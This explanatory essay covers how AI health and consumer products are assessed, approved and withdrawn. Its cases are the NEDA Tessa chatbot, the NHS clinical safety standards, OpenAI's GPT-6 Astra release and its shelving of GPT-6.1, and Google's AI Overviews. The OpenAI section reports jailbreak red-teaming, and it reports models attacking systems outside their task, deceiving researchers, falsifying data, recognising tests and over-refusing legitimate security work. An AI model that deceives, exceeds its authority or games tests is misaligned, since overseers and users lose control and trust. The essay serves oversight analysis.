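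NEDA took Tessa down quickly, but the generative version had been live for at least five months, so nearly all of the exposure came before anyone at NEDA recognised the problem. Thompson told Vice News that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that NEDA had not seen such replies before, according to The Washington Times (2023). The number of those people who got a generated answer is unknown. The fault became obvious only when news stories about NEDA's helpline drew large numbers of visitors, many of whom tested Tessa by asking about weight loss.

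Tessa was supposed to send only approved text, so a simple software check could have found the problem sooner by comparing every reply with the approved list. It would have flagged the first generated sentence, whether or not that sentence was harmful. Monthly transcript reviews, like those the research team held in 2020, would probably have caught the problem too.

NEDA was closing its human helpline at the same time. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year. Five or six paid staff and between 90 and 165 volunteers ran it, and they were overwhelmed. 46% of people who contacted the helpline got no immediate response, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. NEDA's managers said that more callers were in crisis, that volunteers had no training for this and that the charity's legal risk and insurance costs were rising. Four days after their vote to unionise was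 certified, staff learned that they would lose their jobs, though NEDA denied any connection.

Thompson denied that the chatbot replaced the helpline. But NEDA's board chair had told staff in March to expect "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June, so volunteers had good reason to think it did. Once Tessa was gone, NEDA's website offered a screening questionnaire and a map of resources, and the charity directed people in crisis to 988, the national suicide and crisis line.

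By April 2025, NEDA's *Get Help* page listed three helplines run by other organisations. Two gave opening hours, which together covered 65 of the 168 hours in a week and none of the weekend. The page also listed 988 and a crisis text service, but no chatbot. Thompson had said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. Some later developers have kept to scripted chatbots. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a rule-based chatbot in its first six months of public use.

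### The two NHS safety standards

Two English standards, published by the Data Coordination Board, divide responsibility between the company that makes a product and the organisation that uses it. DCB0129 applies to makers and DCB0160 to hospitals and other care organisations. Under these standards, Cass would have had to assess the risks of its upgrade, and NEDA the risks of offering the upgraded chatbot to its visitors.

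Both processes begin with a hazard log, a more formal version of the pharmacy chain's hazard list. For each hazard, a typical NHS log records the possible causes, the clinical impact, the existing controls and a risk rating. It also lists proposed controls, a second rating that takes them into account, and who is responsible for any remaining risk.

The rating combines likelihood and severity, each on a five-step scale. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard* defines medium likelihood as "Possible" and very low as "Negligible or nearly negligible". It rates the deaths of several patients as catastrophic and a single death as major, one step lower. The grid in the *UK Core Hazard Log* converts each combination of likelihood and severity into a score from 1 to 5. A hazard with major severity scores 5 if its likelihood is very high, 4 if high, 3 if medium or low, and 2 if very low. A score of 5 is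 unacceptable. A score of 3 is undesirable, and an organisation should accept it only if reducing the risk further is impractical.

The assessors then build a clinical safety case, which is all the evidence that the product is safe enough for its intended use. A report summarises the argument, and the clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, has to approve it. The maker and the care organisation each need such an officer. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* that a maker can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but every organisation that adopts the product must make its own assessment under DCB0160.

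A maker has to review its case when the product changes or when customers report clinical incidents. A care organisation has to assess the risks when it introduces, uses, updates and retires the product. Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* quotes a letter in which the health minister Gillian Merron said that, for electronic patient records, the duty covers the whole life of the technology, "including version upgrades".

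### One hazard from cause to remaining risk

For example, an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes might leave out a patient's passing remark that penicillin once gave them hives. The log entry might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Omitted allergy |
|---|---|
| Possible causes | A cough covers the word, the tool struggles with the patient's accent, or the model treats the remark as small talk |
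| Clinical impact | Another clinician later prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a reaction that could be fatal |
| Existing control | Prescribers normally ask about allergies before giving a new drug |
| First rating | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 |
| New controls | The clinician reads and approves every draft. The software won't save a note until the clinician has confirmed the patient's allergies. Staff compare a sample of recordings with the notes each month |
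| Second rating | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 |
| Owner of the remaining risk | The hospital's medical director |

The controls make the harm less likely, but a reaction would be just as severe, so only the likelihood changes.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much each control could contribute. Suppose a group of hospitals uses the tool in 500,000 consultations a year, and in 1% of them the patient mentions an allergy that isn't yet on record. If the tool omits 5% of these 5,000 allergies, 250 drafts will lack one. Clinicians notice 70% of the omissions when they read the drafts, which leaves 75. The compulsory question about allergies catches 80% of those, leaving 15. If one in 50 of these patients is later given the drug they are allergic to, that will happen about once every three years, compared with five times a year without the new controls.

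Safety officers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "very low". Once in more than 1.6 million consultations is close to negligible for any one patient, but over ten years it will probably happen to somebody. If an officer chose "low" instead, the score would go back to 3, the same as before the controls. The grid is useful for ranking hazards by importance but too coarse to show whether a control has worked, so the log should also include the estimated numbers.

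The remaining risk can also grow without any change to the software. Omissions are hard to notice when the rest of the note reads well, and clinicians who have approved hundreds of good drafts tend to read the next one less carefully. If they caught 40% of omissions instead of 70%, the number left in the records would double from 15 to 30. The monthly comparison with recordings is meant to detect such a decline.

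### The 2025 guidance on note-drafting tools

NHS England first issued guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025, and the UK government presented it as a way to encourage their use. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reported that NHS England asked organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, complete the DCB0160 documents and assess the risks to patients' data. In further guidance in April 2026, NHS England said that clinicians don't need explicit consent to use the tools in a patient's care but must be open about them, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

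The second version, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, lists missing information among the hazards and names overreliance as a risk. It requires users to review and approve the tool's output before anyone acts on it. Hospitals should also collect and analyse their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's. A trial period doesn't exempt a supplier from the rules and can last no more than four months.

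The guidance warns that generative products may acquire new functions unintentionally, or because a user's instructions push them beyond their purpose. Something similar happened with Tessa. A tool that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but one that summarises the consultation probably is, and one that suggests treatments may be too. An update could therefore change a product's legal status as well as its risks.

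NHS England also keeps a register of suppliers, which could save hospitals a lot of repeated work. But suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their evidence is complete. Hospitals would be wrong to treat a place on the register as clinical approval, since NHS England says it doesn't endorse any of the suppliers.

### How well organisations follow the standards

The standards are formally a strict release gate, as official NHS advice tells developers they can't market a product that doesn't meet DCB0129. But most products in use seem to lack the required documents. In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, and 204 replied. Among products with usable data, 17.3% had safety cases under both standards and 70.1% had no documented safety case. Thirteen organisations reported that everything they used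 was fully covered, and 16 reported that nothing was.

A missing document doesn't prove that a product is unsafe, or even that nobody thought about its risks. The survey covered all kinds of health software, so it can't show how often hospitals assess AI tools. Some of the counts are also doubtful. Three hospital organisations, for example, said they used only three digital products each. But such errors are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 70%, and when an update arrives, an organisation can't use safety cases it can't find. Ben Jeeves, who chairs a council of clinical safety officers, called the results alarming but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

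One cause is that safety officers have too little time. A follow-up study, summarised by BMJ Group in August 2026, found that hospital trusts, the bodies that run NHS hospitals, had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The earlier survey found an average of 107 products per trust, which works out at about 82 per full-time officer, or less than three working days a year for each product, including updates and incidents. The actual time may be lower, since most officers do the job alongside other duties. The researchers also blamed poor understanding of the standards and weak oversight. Nobody routinely checks compliance, and the researchers want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, to start doing so.

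According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, care organisations currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than the duty to comply that "mandatory" suggests. Changes to the law that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a stricter duty that can also cover IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards.

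That revision has begun. The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England accepts that they don't deal adequately with AI or with software that changes often. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 wanted the standards to stay compulsory, and participants widely supported heavier requirements for riskier products. HTN reported that a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and asked, among other things, whether other risk standards should replace these and whether they should apply to medical devices. NHS England will publish a response before it rewrites the standards, so the 2018 versions still apply.

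### Whether one clinician can approve a changing model

Critics can fairly object that a single named clinician can't judge a model that changes every few weeks. The officer may know how dangerous a missing allergy is but be unable to predict whether an update will make the model omit allergies more often. With three days a year per product, they will also be tempted to sign whatever the supplier sends. Their signature then falsely reassures patients and lets managers blame the officer if something goes wrong.

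However, the officer doesn't have to understand how the model works internally. Doctors prescribe many drugs without being able to explain every chemical step, because trials have measured what the drugs do. A safety officer can likewise ask how many allergies the new version missed in a fixed set of recordings, and refuse the update if it missed more than the old version. They can also consult engineers and other specialists. The argument for naming one person is that somebody has to make the decision, and a committee may be worse if its members all assume that someone else has checked.

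Measured results don't solve the shortage of time. The BMJ study proposes assessing products centrally and leaving each organisation to manage its local risks. This makes sense for the note-drafting tool. One national team could test how often the tool omits allergies, and each hospital would then check that it works with local accents and that its own clinicians read the drafts.

Regulators can also approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise a "predetermined change control plan". Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The plan describes the changes the maker intends, how it will make and test each one, the results the new version must achieve, and the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan along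 with the device, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

For the note-drafting tool, a plan might allow retraining on more regional accents. Before each release, the maker would run the new version on 300 new recordings that mention an allergy, and would release it only if it omitted no allergies. The safety officer would approve the test once instead of judging every update. By the rule of three, passing the test would put the omission rate below about 1%. That could mean up to 50 omissions a year among the 5,000 allergies in the earlier example, so clinicians would still have to read the drafts.

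A plan can cover only changes that someone has foreseen. It also depends on the maker controlling its own product. If the tool uses a language model supplied by another company, the maker must be able to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

Cass's upgrade would have fallen outside any sensible plan for Tessa, because it replaced replies that clinicians had read with ones that nobody had read. A change that large should go back to a clinician who can refuse it. To ensure the clinician hears about it first, a hospital's contract should require the supplier to announce every change to the model, its instructions or its functions in advance, and let the hospital keep the old version until its safety officer approves the new one.

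## GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after concluding that the model could carry out serious cyberattacks. Later that month, the company refused to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Before releasing its most advanced models, OpenAI assesses how much damage a model could do, and then whether the safeguards are strong enough for that level of danger. An NHS safety officer, by contrast, assesses whether a product is safe for the patients who will use it.

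### How the Preparedness Framework works

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning how much a model can speed up AI research. Each has two capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra requirements.

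| Level | What the model could do | What OpenAI must have in place |
|---|---|---|
| Below High | Adds little to the risk of severe harm | The ordinary checks for any update |
| High | Makes existing routes to severe harm easier | Sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Opens new routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release |

Staff first test the model and report on its abilities. If the model reaches a threshold, a second report describes the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. The advisory group therefore has no veto, like the well-being council that opposed adult mode, but its review is a fixed step in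 the process.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the company turns test results into a rating. To decide whether Astra reached High in biology, OpenAI tested it on four sets of questions about laboratory work, with pass marks based on human experts' scores. Astra scored 63% on one set of 60 questions, below the pass mark of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. This is a sensible precaution because a model that refuses a dangerous question may still know the answer, and someone who gets round the refusal could obtain it. Astra passed three of the four sets, so OpenAI rated it High.

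The safeguards are harder to judge than the abilities because the framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves a lot to the decision-makers' judgement.

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says it now writes safety cases, similar to the NHS documents of the same name. It also now reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to stop it.

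### Why OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's release, other OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI responded by pausing some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its own systems more secure. It kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

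Soon after the break-in, OpenAI realised that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's experts had Astra try to attack a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours. Its first successful attack on the browser took 29 hours, but the experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the public version.

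Irregular, an outside security company, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, but it never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Both findings may be right, because the two teams tested different targets. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical. The rating obliged OpenAI to do more work before the launch, so it is some evidence that the company applied its thresholds honestly.

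Because the Critical level requires safeguards during development, OpenAI also set up a gate for its own staff. Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before employees could use it to write code, and access stayed limited for an initial period. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks but now considered the safeguards sufficient. It launched the model two days later. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) quotes the company's plan to start with "a limited set of organizations" and open the model to paying users over the following days. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) also reports a staged release. Most rare faults will not show up in a few days of use by selected organisations, which may also have been more careful than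 the general public.

### What the red teams tried

Much of the testing before launch concerned jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI ran regression tests, which repeat old attacks to check that they still fail, and found no significant weakening. It also searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and added protections against them. One part of the automated testing used the equivalent of running a single A100, a common AI chip, for about 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years.

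Four private organisations also tried to jailbreak Astra. OpenAI told them which layer of its defences had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users don't get. A jailbreak counted only if it got the model to give forbidden help and left it able to do the work well. None of them found one that met this standard.

That is a good result, but it is hard to say how good. OpenAI's own testers, who unlike the outside teams could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks. OpenAI's card also omits how often the four organisations could break Astra with its safeguards removed, a figure that, as Kaur noted, developers almost never publish.

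The company also tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts. If someone tried ten of these at random, at least one would get through about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). The test covered only the model. In normal use, an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers OpenAI runs on live traffic.

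### Different limits for different users

OpenAI varied the limits on Astra's abilities according to how much it trusted the user, because much security work is useful to both attackers and defenders.

| User | Help with cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Some work with both defensive and offensive uses, but no large-scale searches for new flaws |
| Account that OpenAI considers higher risk | Refusal of most work that could also help an attacker |
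| Approved defender in the Daybreak Blue programme | Much more help with finding, confirming and repairing flaws |

This partly switches off the model for some users, including honest ones. A security engineer often needs to demonstrate that a flaw is real before anyone will fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations under the ordinary limits and 92% under Daybreak Blue. An engineer without approval, at a small charity for example, would get almost none of this help. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

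Daybreak Blue also moves some of the risk from the model to the approval process. If OpenAI approves the wrong person, or a criminal steals an approved account, the stricter limits no longer apply. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

Biology has a similar trade-off. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

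### The headline results

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, called Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to do what OpenAI and its users intended. The system card gives the detailed results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak prompts about cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Refused jailbreak prompts about the most serious biological harm | 10.3% | 98.2% |
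| Obeyed harmful instructions hidden in outside content, at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Caused harm such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in simulated office work, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attacked systems outside its assigned task in very hard cybersecurity tests | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious flags for misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

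Some of these comparisons overstate Astra's improvement. Models acting as attackers wrote the jailbreak prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to do badly. The coding result is more useful because OpenAI based the tasks on its employees' real work. The fall from 73 flags to 34 is also too large to be due to chance.

Even so, 34 flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600. At that rate, a million similar customer tasks a day would produce about 630 serious flags daily. The flagged behavior included using access that nobody had clearly given Astra and granting an automated helper more permissions than the job required. OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from customers' work, so the rate for customers could be higher or lower.

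Astra also mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 9.6% of the coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, although a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning gave less warning of misbehaviour than its predecessor's. The company released the model anyway because Astra misbehaved less often in tests. This is a weak justification, since reading a model's reasoning is one way to check whether its good behaviour in tests is genuine. OpenAI said it would not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new evidence of good behaviour, but its card doesn't state the limit.

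On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to stress that seeing no failures in its tests did not prove Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to keep releasing models quickly. Its president, Greg Brockman, had called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

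*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on what went wrong. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

The bar therefore seems to have concerned the model's behaviour more than its abilities. The two main worries were whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by these terms. He took the first to mean that a goal doesn't give a model permission to do whatever might help achieve it.

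It is unclear which of OpenAI's rules GPT-6.1 failed. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, which covers these faults. They could also count under the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI's safeguards for a model with Critical cyber abilities have to cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by criminals.

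The reports attribute the decision to OpenAI and don't name a person or committee. Under the framework, the leadership would have made it with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. We would learn a lot about how the gate works under pressure if we knew whether an executive overruled the staff to stop the launch or the staff persuaded a reluctant executive.

It is also unclear how bad the held-back model was. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes exceeded its authority, and OpenAI released it. The company judged Astra largely by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a low standard because Sol had attacked systems outside its task in more than half of the hardest cybersecurity tests. If OpenAI published a maximum rate, such as one serious flag per 5,000 coding tasks, outsiders could check whether it held both models to the same standard. GPT-6 Astra's rate of one in 1,600 would have exceeded that limit.

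The outside scientists welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate releasing it. Baronchelli also warned that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict. Barez wanted independent oversight so that such choices wouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought the talk of slowing down missed the point, and called on governments to set clear rules.

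OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 is the best public evidence so far that its gate can stop a finished product. The refusal came before the launch, so no customer lost a service, and the fallback was GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. OpenAI would have found it harder to hold back GPT-6.1 if a competitor had just released something much better, or if its own newest model had been a year old.

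### What had changed when GPT-6.2 Astra came out

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal, together with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Between the refusal and the launch, it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the 6.1 series, so the refusal had not stopped all work on the series.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the ratings of the new models.

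| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | Critical | High | Below High |

OpenAI treated Critical cyber ability as exceptional in September, but by November even its model for everyday work had it. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for self-improvement, a level the 2025 framework compares to giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant.

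At the same time, OpenAI tightened its safeguards against cyberattacks and warned that they could hinder some security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). But *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that paying users got the new models on launch day. GPT-6 Astra had gone to selected organisations first.

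None of this shows whether OpenAI had fixed GPT-6.1's reported faults, which were dishonesty and exceeding its authority. Ratings measure what a model can do, and cyber safeguards mainly limit what users can get from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", a heading that GPT-6 Astra's card lacked. This suggests that OpenAI had expanded its honesty tests.

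The most convincing evidence of a repair would be the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests and on new ones that OpenAI hadn't used in training. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the cause of the problem.

### What outside testers can add

The UK government's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked systems outside its task, which it had never done in OpenAI's similar test. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

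The institute couldn't tell how far this predicted real behaviour, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation. It might behave better on the real internet, or it might mistake a real system for a simulated one. Customers can still act on the result by stating the limits of a task explicitly. OpenAI published the finding and released the model, so the test informed the release decision but didn't block it.

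Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had only three days with Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs, which by the rule of three would put the rate below about one in 6,700. But at its highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being in a test in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

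Longer access would help with the shortage of time. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

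These embedded assessors can see far more than a team that visits for three days, and they may notice when a company changes a test or ignores a warning. They can also publish what they find. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, while OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Even limited redactions can matter a lot. When METR assessed in November how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped competitors.

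Bank examiners are also backed by a regulator that can order a bank to stop, whereas AI assessors depend on publicity, which works best before a launch. If OpenAI delays a critical report until a month after a release, millions of people will already have used the model. A company could fix much of this weakness by promising not to launch until its assessors have published, or at least until they have given the board a written opinion.

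The companies' own commitments go further on paper. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their shared elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights against theft, and conditions for halting a release when safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is an example of such a commitment in use.

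But each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether its model has reached them and can change the policy later. OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is arguably reasonable, since holding back one model does less good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But the provision could also weaken the gate when competition is fiercest, and let the least careful company lower the standard for the rest.

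## Google's AI Overviews and Apple's news summaries

Unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, which never reached customers, Google's AI Overviews and Apple's notification summaries were already in wide use when they went wrong. Each company switched off only part of its feature. Google stopped showing overviews for some searches, a change it could make on its own servers. Apple stopped summarising alerts from news apps in January 2025, a month after the BBC complained, and had to send the change to phones in a system update. In July 2026, Google and Meta each withdrew a newer feature much faster, Google after about 30 hours and Meta after about 77.

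### The errors of May 2024

An AI Overview is a written answer that appears above Google's search results. Google opened the feature to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, and within two weeks people were sharing strange answers. One treated "How many rocks should I eat?" as a serious question, and another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

Google's post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, explains that the language model works together with the ordinary search system and shows only information that top web results support. This makes the model less likely to invent facts, but it can still repeat a bad source. Hardly any serious pages discuss eating rocks, so the overview drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The suggestion to use glue came from a discussion forum.

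Google tested the feature before launch with red-teaming, samples of typical searches and a trial on a share of live traffic. According to the company, practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. Even a very large random sample of searches would therefore probably have missed the question. After the launch, people also typed in nonsense to provoke errors, so the searches no longer resembled the ones Google had sampled.

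That explains why Google missed this question, but the company could have foreseen this type of error because satire and forum jokes are a familiar part of the web. A red team could have collected 200 satirical articles and asked AI Overviews the question each one jokingly answers.

Google also complained about faked screenshots. It said that overviews giving dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy or leaving dogs in cars had never appeared, and it encouraged people to check by running the searches themselves. But if a search doesn't show the overview, that doesn't prove the screenshot is fake, because Google may have removed the overview since. A company that keeps a record of its answers can quickly check whether a screenshot is real, which helps it decide whether to stop a feature.

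According to the post, Google found content violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. If a billion different queries produced overviews each day, that rate would mean up to about 140 violations daily. But the rate counts each query once, however many people type it, so one bad answer to a popular question could reach thousands of readers. It also includes only the violations Google found, and leaves out wrong answers that don't break a content policy.

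### Switching off by topic

Google made more than a dozen changes. Several limited triggering, the decision whether to show an overview for a search. The company improved its detection of nonsensical questions, restricted overviews for searches where they weren't helping, and tightened the rules for health searches. It already aimed to show no overviews for hard news, where facts change quickly. Other changes limited the use of satire and forum advice.

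This partial switch-off takes little effort. Google's servers decide whether to show an overview each time someone searches, so a new rule takes effect without anyone installing anything. The rule can cover only one subject. The fallback is already on the page, because Google produces the ordinary results anyway. Google therefore doesn't need to find people to take over, whereas the pharmacy chain in the earlier example needs 174 pharmacists to answer the phone.

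The fallback isn't always safer, though. For years Google has shown featured snippets, short extracts from web pages that appear above the other results. Google says that in its tests, overviews were about as accurate as snippets. If a snippet replaces a removed overview, the reader may see the same unsuitable information, though it will come from a single page that they can open and judge.

### The health answers of January 2026

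In January 2026, a Guardian investigation found that some of Google's AI Overviews gave misleading medical information. Storyboard18 reported that someone who asked for the normal range for liver blood tests got a list of numbers that did not account for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Specialists warned that people with serious liver disease could conclude they were well and skip follow-up care, according to Observatorio Global's *Google removes some of its AI summaries*.

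Suppose an overview gives 50 as the upper limit for a liver enzyme, but a woman's laboratory uses 35 for women. A result of 45 would be normal according to the overview, but her doctor would want to repeat the test. The figure of 50 might come from a reputable hospital and be correct for that hospital's patients, so checking that a good web page supports the number wouldn't catch the error.

Waiting for complaints would not catch these medical errors either. People laughed at the glue advice because they could see it was wrong, but a patient who wrongly believes she is healthy has no reason to complain. Someone with medical knowledge has to look for such errors, as the doctors did in the Stanford study of ChatGPT.

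Google removed overviews for some of the searches on 11 January, according to *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* (Edwards, 2026). Those searches included "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed two days later that neither search produced an overview.

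Google removed overviews only for specific phrases and left them on for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). The Guardian found that slightly reworded versions of the same questions could still trigger an overview. A Google spokesperson said that the company doesn't comment on individual removals but acts when summaries lack context or break its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

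Google also said in its defence that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples, but they did so after publication, which is much weaker than expert sign-off. A clinician asked to approve liver tests as a topic before launch could have insisted that every answer tell patients to use the range printed on their own results.

### Why rewording defeats the switch

People can ask for the normal range of a liver test in hundreds of ways. They may name a particular enzyme, misspell it, or type in their own result and ask whether it is too high. A rule that blocks exact phrases stops only the wordings on its list. A classifier can recognise the subject in most wordings, but it will also block some harmless questions.

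To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 searches a day concern liver tests, and 10,000 of them ask about normal ranges. The two blocked phrases account for 2,500 of those 10,000. A classifier catches 90% of the questions about ranges and wrongly blocks 5% of the other liver-test searches.

| Rule | Risky overviews still shown each day | Harmless overviews lost each day |
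|---|---|---|
| Block two exact phrases | 7,500 | 0 |
| Block questions that a classifier identifies as being about normal ranges | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Block every search about liver tests | 0 | 90,000 |

The classifier looks like the best of the three. If it blocks a harmless overview, the user has to open a web page instead, which takes perhaps a minute, whereas a risky overview may lead someone to miss an important appointment. Google can therefore reasonably block many harmless overviews to stop one dangerous one.

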